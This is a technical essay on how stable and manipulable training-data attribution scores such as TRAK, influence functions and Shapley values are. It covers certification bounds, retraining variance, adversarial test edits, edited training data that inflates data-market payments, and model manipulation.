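The formulas do give an upper limit on ε. Two training examples i and j can differ in score by at most √SI(test) × (√SI(i) + √SI(j)). The half-widths of their intervals add up to 2εR times the same quantity. The gap can exceed that sum only if

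ε < 1/(2R)

The algorithm never uses a test self-influence above 2R², so L cannot exceed 2√2 × R³. The reported L of 1.01 × 10⁶ therefore requires R to be at least 71. A pair can be certified only if ε is below about 0.007, unless the algorithm has reduced the test image's self-influence.

Certifying most pairs probably requires a much smaller radius. The limit of 0.007 assumes that one training vector points in exactly the same direction as the test vector and the other in the opposite direction. If both training vectors have cosine similarities with the test vector between -0.1 and 0.1, the limit falls to 0.0007.

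A Wasserstein radius of 0.007 allows all 50,000 images to move by 0.007 each, or one image to move by about 350 while the rest stay fixed. If R is 71, no two training images are more than 142 apart, so a move of 350 can take an image across the data and well beyond it. However, the constant L applies only to images of length at most R. With a radius of ε = 0.0007, a single image could move by 35, which might not be enough to cover replacing it with a very different one.

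The guarantee is much weaker when every image changes. A natural distance of 0.007 is about 0.01% of the length of the longest training vector. In the direction with the smallest eigenvalue, it corresponds to a Euclidean change of only 0.00007 in the features. Slight measurement error in every record could easily exceed that.

Certification also becomes less reliable for unusual test images. An image unlike the training data can have a very large self-influence, which widens its intervals. Li and colleagues consider this correct, since the model has seen little similar data and its attributions should be uncertain. But their algorithm caps the test self-influence at twice the largest training value. They call the cap conservative, although it narrows the intervals. If an image's self-influence is eight times the largest training value, the cap halves the width of its intervals, and the theorem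 no longer supports the narrower intervals. They do not report how many test images reach the cap.

### A deep network with one trained layer

Li and colleagues used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and trained only its final layer. With the usual loss, this is logistic regression on 512 fixed features, so the training loss is convex. Retraining cannot end in a separate, worse minimum, so the experiment does not include the difficulty that led them to choose TRAK. If every layer were trained, a change to the data would alter about 11 million parameters and the features computed from them.

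The result is still useful to engineers who train a new final layer on a pretrained network, a common practice. It shows that even in this setting a Euclidean certificate can be too loose to certify anything. It does not show that the natural distance would give informative certificates for a network trained end to end.

Even with the network frozen, the certificate does not cover edits to an image's pixels, because its radius is a distance between features. An edit too faint to see can have a large natural distance if it changes the features in a direction of low variance. In *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, Wang et al. attack training images at the pixel level, submitting adversarial examples as training data to exploit the tendency of outliers to score as influential.

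Certificates against pixel changes do exist for the related problem of feature attribution, which scores the pixels of an input, rather than the training examples, by how much they mattered for a prediction. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2025) certifies the pixel scores of any feature-attribution method. Randomised smoothing combines the results from many noisy copies of an input, and the guarantee applies to the combined result. Because the noise is added to the pixels, the certified radius refers to changes in the image itself.

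### Certified order and true influence

A TRAK ranking can be certified as stable and still be wrong. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) compare TRAK with true influence, which they define as the change in a model's output when one training example is deleted and the model is retrained. They assume the model has fewer parameters than training examples, as in Li and colleagues' experiment, and analyse each of TRAK's approximations separately.

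The Newton-step formula adds negligible error, but the linear approximation of the network can add an error as large as the influence itself, so TRAK's exact ranking can differ considerably from the true one. TRAK still separates training examples with a very large influence on a test point from those with very little. But when two examples are close in the true ranking, a certificate for their TRAK order is weak evidence about which has more influence.

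The random projection in step 2 can obscure even the large differences. In a simulation with three classes and 200 parameters, Tong and colleagues compared the influence of training examples on themselves, which is usually large, with their influence on independent test points. They divided the 5th percentile of the self-influences by the 95th percentile of the influences on test points, so a ratio above 1 means the two groups barely overlap.

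| Method | Ratio |
|---|---|
| True influence | 1.66 |
| TRAK formula without projection | 1.49 |
| Projected to 150 dimensions | 1.42 |
| Projected to 100 dimensions | 1.11 |
| Projected to 50 dimensions | 0.89 |
| Projected to 20 dimensions | 0.42 |

Li and colleagues' algorithm has no projection step, so it avoids this loss. But for a network with millions of parameters, Q would be too large to invert without projection, so an engineer would have to certify scores that the projection had already distorted.

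Li and colleagues offer some evidence that their rankings are useful. For a small two-layer network on MNIST, removing the highest-ranked examples raised the test loss 2.1 times as fast as removing random ones. On 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, removing the highest-ranked examples did not consistently lower accuracy. They suggest that many of these images were outliers, ambiguous cases or labelling errors. If so, the scores may still identify images that strongly affect the model. However, the experiment does not show that the certified order matches the order of true influence.

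### Self-influence and mislabelled images

Li and colleagues also used self-influence to find labelling errors. They gave wrong labels to 5,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and ranked all the images by self-influence. A randomly chosen mislabelled image ranked above a randomly chosen clean one 97.0% of the time, and mislabelled images had an average self-influence 5.12 times as high. The top 10,000 images (20%) contained 94.1% of the errors, or about 4,705 mislabelled images, compared with 1,000 in a random selection of the same size.

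Li and colleagues explain this result through stability, saying that mislabelled images lie in sparse regions of the feature space, where self-influence is high and attribution scores are hard to certify. But the earlier layers of the network were frozen, so a wrong label could not change an image's 512 features. It changes the loss gradient instead. If the model gives an image's true class a probability of 99%, the gradient is about 100 times as long when the label is wrong as when it is right. Self-influence therefore partly measures how low a probability the model gives to the label, which the training loss measures more simply. Li and colleagues do not compare self-influence with training loss.

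High self-influence does not make an example hard to certify, because doubling the length of ψ(train) doubles both the example's Lipschitz constant and its score. When the example is compared with one whose feature vector is close to zero, certification requires only that the cosine of the angle between ψ(train) and ψ(test) exceed 2εR.

A training example's self-influence limits how far its score can move in absolute terms. If a change to the test image moves its feature vector by a natural distance d, the score changes by at most √SI(train) × d. This bound holds exactly for a fixed network, with no first-order approximation. An example with a self-influence of 2,500 can gain or lose up to 50 points per unit of distance, compared with 5 points for an example with a self-influence of 25.

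## Testing scores with noise and adversarial changes to the test input

Because the TRAK bounds apply to changes in features, an engineer who wants to know what an edit to the pixels does has to make the edit and recompute the scores. A useful test has three stages:

1. Retrain the model with several random seeds, keep the data the same, and measure how much the scores vary.
2. Take one trained model, add random noise of a chosen size to each test input and recompute the scores.
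3. Search for the perturbation of the same size that changes the scores most.

Each stage should report the rank correlation between the old and new scores and the overlap between their top-ranked examples. The last two stages should also report the largest observed change in a score divided by the size of the edit. Influence scores depend on the test label as well as the input, so the label should stay fixed, and edits that change the model's prediction need separate treatment.

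The retraining stage comes first because it provides a baseline for the other results. If rankings from two seeds have a correlation of 0.8, then noise that leaves a correlation of 0.95 adds little to the existing uncertainty, while an edit that lowers the correlation to 0.1 adds a great deal.

### Variation between retrainings

Very small differences in training can change a score. In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network twice on part of MNIST, changing only the order of the first two images of one class. An image had a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. Across several random seeds, they also found inconsistent scores from influence functions, TRAK and TracIn, which sums the similarity between training and test gradients at several points during training.

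They measured consistency by selecting a set of examples in each run and dividing the number selected in both of two runs by the number selected in at least one. This ratio, the Jaccard similarity, is 1 for identical sets. It needs a baseline, because two random selections of a fifth of the data already have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.11.

Panda and colleagues propose a score that takes the variation into account. Imagine training many models with an example and many without it, and recording each model's loss on a test input. Their score, f-influence, measures how easily someone could tell the two groups of losses apart. If both groups follow normal distributions with the same spread, it is

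μ = (difference between the average losses) / (standard deviation between runs)

If removing an example raises the average loss by 0.02 and the standard deviation between runs is also 0.02, μ is 1. A test for whether the example was removed that wrongly flags 16% of the models trained with it would miss half of those trained without it. If the standard deviation is 0.2, μ is only 0.1, and one retraining provides almost no information about the example.

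Training hundreds of models for every example would take too much computation, so the algorithm estimates μ from a single run. After each pass through the data, it compares the test gradient with the gradients of a batch that includes the example and a batch that excludes it. It then subtracts the corresponding values computed with an auxiliary model to make successive measurements less dependent on one another. The estimate relies on variation within a run, which may differ from the variation between runs.

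The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with three seeds and applied f-influence to it. For each training instruction, they divided the standard deviation of its score across seeds by the absolute value of its mean. Averaged over the training set, this ratio was 64% lower for f-influence than for LESS, a variant of TracIn for language models. But the ratio becomes very large when the mean is close to zero, and LESS scores can be very small. One instruction scored 0.04 under LESS and 2.64 under f-influence. The f-influence algorithm also tries many thresholds and keeps the estimate with the largest absolute value, which pushes scores away from zero. This may explain part of the 64% reduction, and a rank correlation between seeds would be a more direct comparison. The f-influence scores were also more useful for finding biased instructions that the researchers had planted. For one topic, the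 top fifth of the ranking contained over 60% of them, compared with 44% for LESS.

Averaging scores over seeds makes a ranking more stable, but examples with the same average can affect individual runs in importantly different ways. Panda and colleagues compare an example whose removal always raises accuracy by 0.1% with another whose removal raises it by 1% in one run out of ten. The average effects are equal, but someone who plans to retrain once should remove the first, while someone who will train dozens of models and keep the best should remove the second. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, found a similar conflict in a small regression problem. Removing one example shifted the average prediction the most. Removing a different one made retrained models disagree with one another much more and caused the largest change in the whole distribution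 of predictions, measured by Wasserstein distance. An engineer should therefore choose how to summarise the runs before testing and use the same summary at every stage.

The test inputs also have to stay the same across retrainings. In a feature-attribution experiment in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), the order of 162 feature pairs (37%) was unstable when each seed had its own test set. With one fixed test set, 102 pairs (23%) were unstable, so more than a third of the apparent instability had come from the choice of test data.

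The choice of test inputs matters just as much when a score summarises behaviour over many inputs. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) computed weights for 75 features of a language model on different samples of 2,000 prompts. The weight vectors were similar across samples, with cosine similarities of about 0.8, but pairs of samples shared only two to four of their top five features.

Grouping training examples can make the results more reproducible. *From Behavior to Provenance* (2026) attributes the behaviour of models for tabular data to the synthetic tasks used to train them. Across seeds and checkpoints, the stability of the task rankings was 0.85 for influence functions, 0.80 for TracIn and 0.78 for TRAK. Ranking the processes that generated the tasks, instead of the tasks themselves, raised these figures to 0.91, 0.84 and 0.84. Methods that are each reproducible can still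 disagree about which tasks matter.

### Why random noise misleads

Let g be the gradient of a score with respect to the pixel values of the input. Suppose an edit changes every pixel by either +ε or −ε. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in the score is

ε‖g‖₂ = ε × √(g₁² + g₂² + … + g_d²)

An attacker chooses each sign to match the sign of the gradient, so that every pixel pushes the score the same way. The change is then

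ε‖g‖₁ = ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |g_d|)

Suppose a test input has two pixels, the score's gradients with respect to them are 4 and 3, and each pixel changes by ε = 0.1. An adversary who chooses the sign of each change can shift the score by 0.7. Random signs shift it by 0.7 half the time and by 0.1 the other half, which gives a root-mean-square change of 0.5.

The gap grows with the number of pixels. If the entries of g look like draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the ratio between the two changes is about √(2d/π). This is 44 for a CIFAR-10 image and 413 for a 299 × 299 colour image, which has 268,203 values. The figure of 55 given earlier for CIFAR-10 compared steps of equal Euclidean length, whereas here each pixel has its own limit. The ratio is smaller if a few pixels account for most of the gradient, and falls to 1 if only one pixel matters.

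Taking more noise samples hardly helps. The largest of a million random changes is typically about five times the size of an ordinary one, which is 11% of the worst case for a CIFAR-10 image and just over 1% for the larger image. In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) make the same point about predictions, that adversarial perturbations take little compute to find but random noise rarely produces them unless it is large.

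Independent pixel noise can also underestimate the effect of ordinary edits that change many pixels together. Brightening an image by ε changes the score by ε times the sum of the entries of the gradient g. If positive entries make up 60% of ‖g‖₁ and negative ones 40%, that sum is 0.2‖g‖₁. On a CIFAR-10 image, brightening would then move the score about nine times as far as randomly adding or subtracting ε at each entry. A noise test for photographs should therefore include realistic edits such as recompression, brightening and cropping.

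For text, the natural edits are changes of wording. *Select or Project?* (2026) paraphrases every example in a fine-tuning set and checks whether the paraphrase's gradient is closer to the gradient of its original than to those of other examples. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine language models on invented encyclopedia articles and asked about them in five ways: plainly, with words replaced, inside a role-play, surrounded by irrelevant text, and indirectly. They then ranked the articles by how likely each was to support the model's answer. The best of eleven standard text-search methods placed a correct source in the top ten for 37.3% of answers on average, and a ranker they trained for the purpose did so for 52.2%. Because the true source is known, this kind of test can show whether a changed ranking is also a worse one. But rewording a question may also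 change the model's answer, and therefore the correct ranking. In addition, the methods they tested match texts or internal representations and do not estimate the effect of removing an article, so the results do not transfer directly to influence scores.

### Searching for the worst change

The simplest adversarial search changes every pixel by ε in a single step, matching the sign of the score's gradient at that pixel. An iterative search takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient each time, and usually finds larger changes in the score when the score is nonlinear in the input.

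The search's objective should match how the scores will be used. To push an example out of the top five, an attacker can follow the gradient of the difference between its score and the sixth-ranked example's. If the engineer averages scores over several trained networks, the attacker has to target the average, because an edit that works against one network may have little effect on the others.

The largest score change found per unit of input change is only a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. If an edit of size 0.01 moves a score by 0.09, the constant is at least 9. In the ten-feature logistic model discussed earlier, the upper bound computed after training was about 14, so the true local value would be between 9 and about 14. For a deep network trained end to end, there is usually no useful upper bound, and a search that finds no large change might simply have missed one. Brau and colleagues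 describe how defences against adversarial examples repeatedly looked strong until researchers improved their attacks.

A gradient-based search for adversarial inputs can make attributions look perfectly stable when they are not. Some feature attributions are gradients of the output with respect to the input, so attacking them this way requires second derivatives. In a ReLU network those are zero almost everywhere, which leaves the search with no direction to follow. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) avoided this problem by replacing the ReLU units with a smooth approximation during the search. The resulting images also changed the attributions of the original network.

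Engineers also need to say how they measured the size of the edit. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image change by 0.01, the edit has size 0.01 when measured by the largest change to any value, but 0.55 when measured by Euclidean length. The same experiment therefore gives two lower bounds on the Lipschitz constant that differ by a factor of 55.

### The attack on influence functions

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou also attacked influence functions. They took Inception v3, a 2015 image classifier pretrained on ImageNet, and trained only its last layer to tell roses from sunflowers, using 1,000 images. The model reached 97.5% validation accuracy, and they tested the attack on 200 further images.

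The attack exploits the structure of the influence formula. H⁻¹∇ℓ(train) does not depend on the test image, so one can compute it once for each training image. The attack works in four steps:

1. Find the three training images with the most influence on the original test image.
2. Add up their influences and calculate how this total changes with the input to the last layer.
3. Use backpropagation through the frozen layers to convert this into a gradient for each pixel.
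4. Move every pixel by ε in the direction that reduces the total.

At ε = 8, about 3% of the usual 0–255 pixel range, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five on average. The influences before and after the attack were essentially uncorrelated. Random-sign noise changed the influences much less, lowering the average rank correlation to about 0.8 at ε ≈ 10.

In one case, the network classified the altered picture of a sunflower correctly and with more confidence than before, but the most influential training images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses. For another test image, the attack almost completely reversed the ranking, so that the most helpful training images became the most harmful.

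The trained part of this model was a logistic regression on frozen features, as in the CIFAR-10 certification experiment. By Koh and Liang's gradient formula, a test image's gradient is its feature vector multiplied by the probability of the wrong label. That probability scales every training image's score by the same factor, so a change in confidence alone cannot reorder the training images. The edit could change their order only by changing the feature vector's direction. The sensitivity therefore came from the frozen network, though H⁻¹ may have amplified it.

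The leverage correction would not have removed this sensitivity, because it depends only on the training data, not on the test image.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou explain the fragility partly by the number of pixels. They analyse a model that passes w·x through a smooth curve g. They calculate that an edit of ε per pixel, with signs matching w, changes the gradient for every parameter by the same proportion, ε‖w‖₁ × g″/g′. If the Euclidean length of w stays fixed, ‖w‖₁ can grow with the number of inputs, and so can the effect. But changing every part of the gradient by the same proportion rescales all the scores together and preserves their order. The calculation omits the edit's direct effect on x, which also appears in the gradient, and in this model only that term can change the ranking. The argument therefore explains how an edit can make the scores much larger or smaller, but not how it can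 move roses above sunflowers in the ranking.

The ratio of 413 does not predict the result of this experiment either. It applies to edits small enough for a score to respond linearly, and a change of 8 in every pixel is probably too large for that. Rank correlation also stops falling once two rankings are unrelated, even if the scores keep changing.

There seems to be no direct replication of the influence-function experiment. According to the survey *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023), the experiment came from the first paper to attack explanation methods in this way, and most of the work that followed concerns feature attributions. The quantitative results therefore come from one older network and one two-class task. They show that such attacks are possible, but a current vision model could be more or less sensitive.

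Some papers use "fragile" to mean inaccurate rather than unstable. *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) examines how well influence functions approximate the result of retraining without a training example.

### Robust predictions with unstable scores

An engineer might hope that a network with robust predictions would also have stable attribution scores. A model with one parameter shows why this does not follow:

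f(x; θ) = x + θ × sin(100x)

Suppose training ends at θ = 0. The prediction is then x, so moving the input by 0.031 moves the prediction by 0.031. But the influence score depends on the prediction's derivative with respect to θ, which is sin(100x). Moving x by π/100, or about 0.031, reverses the sign of this derivative.

Suppose the model f(x) = x + θ sin(100x) is trained on two examples with the same input, 0.016, and labels of 0.116 and −0.084. With the loss ½(f − y)², their gradients cancel at θ = 0, the unique minimum. For a test example with input 0.016 and label 1, the first training example has an influence of −0.098 and is helpful. If the test input moves to 0.047, the influence becomes +0.095 and the training example is harmful. Non-convexity does not cause this change, because the model is linear in θ and its training loss is convex. Replacing 100 with 1,000,000 would make the score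 far more sensitive to the test input without changing any of the trained model's predictions, so no bound based only on those predictions can limit the change in its influence scores.

Classifiers with several classes have a similar weakness. Suppose a model is 90% sure that a test image shows a cat and gives the remaining 10% to "lorry". It is 90% sure that a training image shows a dog and again gives the other 10% to "lorry". The last-layer gradients of the two images then include the vectors below, which list each class's predicted probability minus 1 for the correct class or 0 for the others:

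| | Cat | Dog | Lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test image | −0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Training image | 0 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Test image after a small edit | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The dot product of the first two rows is 0.01. If an edit moves the test image's remaining 10% from "lorry" to "dog", the dot product becomes −0.01, although the model still assigns 90% probability to "cat". Methods that compare last-layer gradients multiply this dot product by the similarity between the two images' features, so the score changes sign too. *Class based Influence Functions for Error Detection* (2023) identifies this problem and notes that it affects pairs from different classes. For two images with the same label, the dot product is always positive.

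Experiments on feature attributions also show that explanations can change without a matching change in predictions. *eXIAA* (2025) attacked ResNet-18 and ViT-B16, a newer transformer-based model. ViT-B16's predictions changed less than ResNet-18's, but its explanations changed more.

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou measured the angle between the input edit that changed a prediction fastest and the one that changed the influence scores fastest. If the two directions are nearly perpendicular, an attacker can disturb the scores with little effect on the prediction. This is normal in high dimensions, where two random directions among 268,203 pixel values typically have a cosine of about 0.002. An attack can therefore change the scores without changing the label even if the network has no unusual weakness.

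### Fragile predictions with stable scores

Predictions can also be much more fragile than the scores. One example is a linear model w·x with 10,000 features, fitted to 10,000 training examples with a small penalty on the weights. Each training example i has a single non-zero feature, which no other example shares, so it alone determines the weight wᵢ. Deleting the example sets that weight to zero. Its leave-one-out score on the output for a test input x is therefore wᵢxᵢ, the amount by which the output falls.

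Suppose the test input has 10,000 features, each 1 or −1, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Each training example then has a score of 0.01 or −0.01. If 5,025 scores are positive and 4,975 are negative, the output is 0.5 and the model predicts the positive class. An attacker shifts every feature by 0.01 against the sign of its weight. Each shift lowers the output by 0.0001, so together they lower it by 1, to −0.5. The predicted label changes, although each attribution score moves by only 1%.

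The scores are stable here because each one depends on a single feature, while the prediction adds up 10,000 small effects. In a linear model whose training examples share features, a score can also depend on thousands of pixels, and an attacker can then change it the same way as a prediction.

### What a Lipschitz model does guarantee

For one class of feature attributions, a limit on the model's sensitivity does limit the change in the explanation. These methods remove some of the input's features, for example by replacing them with fixed baseline values, and compare the model's outputs. Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove a bound for attributions based on leave-one-out, Shapley and Banzhaf values, with input features taking the place of training examples. If the model has Lipschitz constant L and the input has d features, then

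length of the change in attributions ≤ 2√d × L × (length of the change in input)

The proof has three steps:

1. Replacing some features with baseline values never moves two inputs further apart, so the output with those features removed changes by at most L times the length of the edit.
2. Each attribution is a weighted average of differences between two such outputs. Both outputs can change, so the attribution changes by at most 2L times the length of the edit.
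3. There are d attributions, and a vector of d numbers that each change by at most 2L has a total change of at most 2L√d.

With L = 1 and 16 features, an edit of length 0.01 changes any one attribution by at most 0.02 and the whole vector by at most 0.08. The same bounds hold if removed features take random values from the data instead of a fixed baseline.

The guarantee weakens if the replacement values depend on the remaining features. Choosing values this way keeps the inputs realistic, but an edit to one feature then also changes the values that replace the others. Lin and colleagues replace L with L + 2BM, where B is the largest possible output and M measures how quickly the distribution of replacement values can change. For two standardised, normally distributed features, M is 0 if they are independent and about 5 if their correlation is 0.99. With B = 1, a correlation of 0.99 therefore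 adds about 10 to the constant.

They describe their bounds as conservative. For images, the bounds can be too loose to be informative. If a CIFAR-10 classifier's output rises from 0 to 1 as all 3,072 pixel values are restored, the average Shapley value is about 0.0003, but the bound allows each Shapley value to change by up to 0.02.

Bounding how much gradient-based feature attributions change between inputs requires a limit on how fast the model's gradient changes. This is a stronger condition than the model being Lipschitz, which limits the size of the gradient but still allows it to change abruptly between nearby inputs.

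The removal argument also applies to training examples if the scores come from retraining. A leave-one-out score is the difference between the outputs of two models, trained with and without the example. If both models have Lipschitz constant L, an edit to the test input changes this difference by at most 2L times the length of the edit. Shapley and Banzhaf values average such differences, so the same bound holds for them if every model trained on a subset has Lipschitz constant L.

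Models retrained on subsets of the data must satisfy this condition too, not just the original model. In the sine example, the trained model has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but refitting without the first training example gives x − 0.1 × sin(100x), whose constant is 11. Networks built to stay within a fixed Lipschitz constant for any parameter values would meet the condition for every subset, but the limit on how much a score can change would still not shrink as the training set grows. With L = 1 and 50,000 training examples that together raise an output from 0 to 1, the average Shapley value is 0.00002, while an edit of length 0.01 could change any value by up to 0.02, a thousand times the average.

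### A fragile method or a fragile network

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou attribute the difference between the explanations of the original and altered images to the fragility of the network, and do not conclude that the attribution methods are broken. An altered image is a different input, and its scores may correctly describe how the network behaves on it. They argue this in detail for saliency maps, a type of feature attribution.

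In the sine example, retraining shows that the influence scores have the right sign for both inputs. Deleting the first training example and refitting changes θ from 0 to −0.1. The test loss then rises from 0.48 to 0.59 at the original input and falls from 0.45 to 0.36 at the altered one. The example was therefore helpful for the original input and harmful for the altered one, so a method that gave it the same score for both would have been wrong.

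Even if attribution scores are accurate, someone who reads the top five training images as the reason for a prediction could receive two largely different lists for pictures they cannot tell apart. But the accuracy of the scores does affect what an engineer should try to fix. If the scores are accurate, smoothing them would hide a real property of the network, and a lasting improvement has to come from changing the network.

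Retraining can show whether the network is fragile or the influence estimate has failed. For the rose and sunflower classifier, an engineer could delete the five most influential images for the original test picture, refit the last layer and record the change in loss on both versions of the picture, then repeat this with the five most influential images for the altered version. If each list has the larger effect on the version it was computed for, as the scores predict, the network is fragile. If the altered picture's list has no more effect on that picture than the original list does, the influence estimate has failed on that input. The check would take little compute because only the last layer needs retraining, on about 1,000 images.

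## Testing scores against manipulated training data and models

A data seller can change the scores through the data it submits for training, but it usually cannot alter a buyer's test inputs. Whoever trains the model can also change the scores by changing the model's parameters. An attack's severity depends on the access it needs, how much it changes the scores or payments, and whether the model loses enough accuracy for someone to notice.

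### Edited training images

The first attack of this kind on an accurate neural network targeted predictions, not attribution scores. In 2017 Koh and Liang trained only the last layer of Inception v3 on 1,800 images to tell dogs from fish, and the model classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of those 591 images separately, they looked for an imperceptible change to the training set that would make the retrained model misclassify it. Changing one training image was enough for 57% of the test images, changing two was enough for 77%, and changing ten was enough for all but one. A change to a single training image could also flip several predictions at once, including those for 16 of 30 photographs of the same dog.

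To find these changes, they differentiated the influence score with respect to the training input x:

change in influence per unit change in x = −∇ℓ(test)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ₓ∇ℓ(train)

Here ∇ₓ∇ℓ(train) contains the rate at which each entry of the training example's gradient changes with each pixel. For each pixel, the result gives the rate at which the image's influence score rises if the model stays fixed. Dividing by n gives the first-order effect of the same edit on the test loss after retraining. To first order, an attack that raises the test loss by 0.1 by editing a training image therefore also raises the predicted benefit of removing that image by 0.1.

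Koh and Liang warn that a model is vulnerable to manipulated training data if a few examples have most of the influence. In the last layer, both the influence of a training image and its derivative are proportional to p, the probability that the model gives the wrong label, so an attacker gains little by altering confidently classified images. Altering ambiguous and mislabelled images was most effective. The model's lowest confidence was 77% (p = 0.23), for a picture containing both a dog and a fish. The next lowest was 90% (p = 0.10).

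An image with low influence can still be vulnerable to manipulation. If its feature vector is at right angles to H⁻¹∇ℓ(test), its influence is zero, but a small edit can turn the vector towards it. An engineer can measure this exposure by computing the derivative with respect to the image, as Koh and Liang suggest.

The edits moved the images in pixel space by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class. In the features that feed the last layer, the images moved about as far as that average distance, so a defender might detect the edits by inspecting the features. The edited images also had to round to the same 8-bit pixel values as the originals, so a buyer who accepted only ordinary 8-bit files would have unknowingly erased the edits.

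### Inflating payments for data

Wang et al. (2024, revised 2025) studied how a seller could make its data rank among the most valuable. In their payment scheme, a developer periodically retrains its model. For each validation example, the developer pays a fixed amount for each of the 100 training examples with the highest scores and nothing for the rest. The seller submits real data with correct labels and may make only small changes to the inputs.

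They tested two attacks, neither of which needs the developer's training data, validation data, model parameters or attribution scores:

- In the Shadow Attack, the seller knows the distribution of the developer's data and the training algorithm. It trains imitation models on similar data and uses them to choose its edits.
- In the Outlier Attack, the seller can only query the predictions of the model from the previous round. It edits its data to make that model less confident of the correct labels, because attribution methods tend to give unusual examples high scores.

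Both attacks assume that most of the training data stays the same from one round to the next. The table shows the seller's share of all payments when it submits its original data and when it submits the edited version.

| Model and data | Attribution method | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, MNIST | Influence function | 0.98% → 4.77% | 0.98% → 6.31% |
| Small network, Digits | Shapley | 1.52% → 4.35% | 1.12% → 2.18% |
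| Convolutional network, MNIST | TRAK | 1.12% → 4.67% | 1.12% → 6.68% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | TRAK | 0.95% → 2.13% | 0.95% → 1.76% |
| Small language model, Shakespeare | TRAK | not tested | 0.35% → 0.92% |

Wang et al. report that the Shadow Attack raised payments to between 206% and 456% of this baseline, and the Outlier Attack to between 185% and 644%. A figure of 200% means the payment doubled. The 456% figure appears to be an error, since the shares listed for that case give 487%.

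On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the seller supplied 100 of the 11,000 training images. With logistic regression, a typical validation digit had about one of the seller's images in its top 100 before the Outlier Attack and about six afterwards. On Tiny ImageNet, a larger photograph collection, 100 edited images out of 60,000 raised the seller's share from 0.09% to 0.56% with the Outlier Attack and to 1.81% with the Shadow Attack.

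Keeping the model or the attribution method secret gave little protection. An attacker with full access to the logistic regression reached 662% of the baseline, compared with 644% using queries alone. On Digits, the same edits roughly doubled or tripled the seller's payments whether the developer used Shapley values, influence functions or TRAK. Attacks using imitation models with a different architecture, ResNet-9 instead of ResNet-18, still raised payments to 206% of the baseline.

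Wang et al. also tried random noise of the same size. It hardly changed the seller's share on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 it raised the share from 0.95% to 1.25%, more than a third of the rise that the Outlier Attack produced. They report one result per setting, so the rise could come from the noise or from ordinary variation between training runs. The CIFAR-10 results also varied with dataset size. With 16,000 training images instead of 11,000, the Shadow Attack reached only 162% of the baseline and the Outlier Attack 384%.

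The Outlier Attack made larger edits than Koh and Liang's, changing pixels by up to 0.03 for the logistic regression and 0.1 for the image networks. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 is about 25 levels on the usual 0–255 scale, although Wang et al. describe the changes as barely visible. In the text experiment, they replaced 15 characters per passage for a model that reads at most 64 characters at a time, which a human reader would probably notice. They report no accuracy figures, so the effect on the accuracy of the developer's model is unknown. A large drop seems unlikely, because the edited data had correct labels and made up only about 1% of the training set in most of the image experiments.

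### A theorem about retraining

The seller chooses its edits using an old model or an imitation, but the developer computes scores on a newly trained one. Wang et al. prove a theorem to explain why the attack survives this change. Suppose the loss is strongly convex and the seller alters one of n training examples. After retraining:

- the influence score of every other example changes by an amount of order 1/n;
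- the altered example's score differs by an amount of order 1/n from the score that the old model would have given it.

The theorem compares two scores of the altered example. It does not cover the change from the original example's score to the altered one's, so it does not limit what the seller gains. In the earlier logistic model with λ = 0.01, an edit of size 0.01 could change the score by as much as 1.5, regardless of the dataset's size.

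The main step of the proof shows that altering one of n training examples moves the parameters by at most 4L/(mn), where L is the largest rate at which the loss can change with the parameters and m is the smallest curvature. With L = 1, m = 0.01 and n = 11,000, the limit is 0.036. But in the main MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments, 1,000 of the training examples were new, 100 from the seller and 900 from other providers. The limit grows in proportion to the number of changed examples, so it rises to about 36, which allows almost any change in the model.

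The experiments did not meet the theorem's assumptions either. Four of the five settings used neural networks, whose losses are not convex, and scored the data with TRAK or Shapley values instead of influence functions. The fifth used logistic regression with influence functions, but Wang et al. mention no penalty on its weights, and without one the logistic loss is not strongly convex. They also trained it for a fixed 30 passes through the data, which may not be enough to reach the minimum. The theorem therefore plausibly explains why the attack succeeded, but the experiments do not test that explanation.

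### Altering the model

The party that computes the scores may also have a reason to cheat, for example by colluding with one of the sellers. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Influence Attributions can be Systematically Altered by Model Manipulation*, assume that this party leaves the training data alone and computes influence scores honestly, but on a model it has deliberately altered. The party needs full control of training, and to avoid suspicion it must keep the altered model's test accuracy close to that of a model trained honestly.

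The preprint *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) gives detailed results for logistic regressions trained on ResNet-50 features from three image datasets. The researchers chose training images at random and tried to move each one to first place in the influence ranking.

| Dataset | Success with accuracy loss of at most 3 points | Best success at any accuracy | Accuracy loss at best success |
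|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 64% | 90% | 5.7 points |
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 88% | 94% | 5.4 points |
| Caltech-101 | 74% | 85% | 3.8 points |

The simpler method of giving the target image more weight during training never moved it to first place. Images that started near the top or bottom of the ranking were the easiest to move because their influence scores were more sensitive to the parameters. Yadav and colleagues also prove that for some datasets, no logistic regression model can rank a particular example among the top k. This protection depends on the dataset, so an engineer cannot assume it applies to a given seller's examples.

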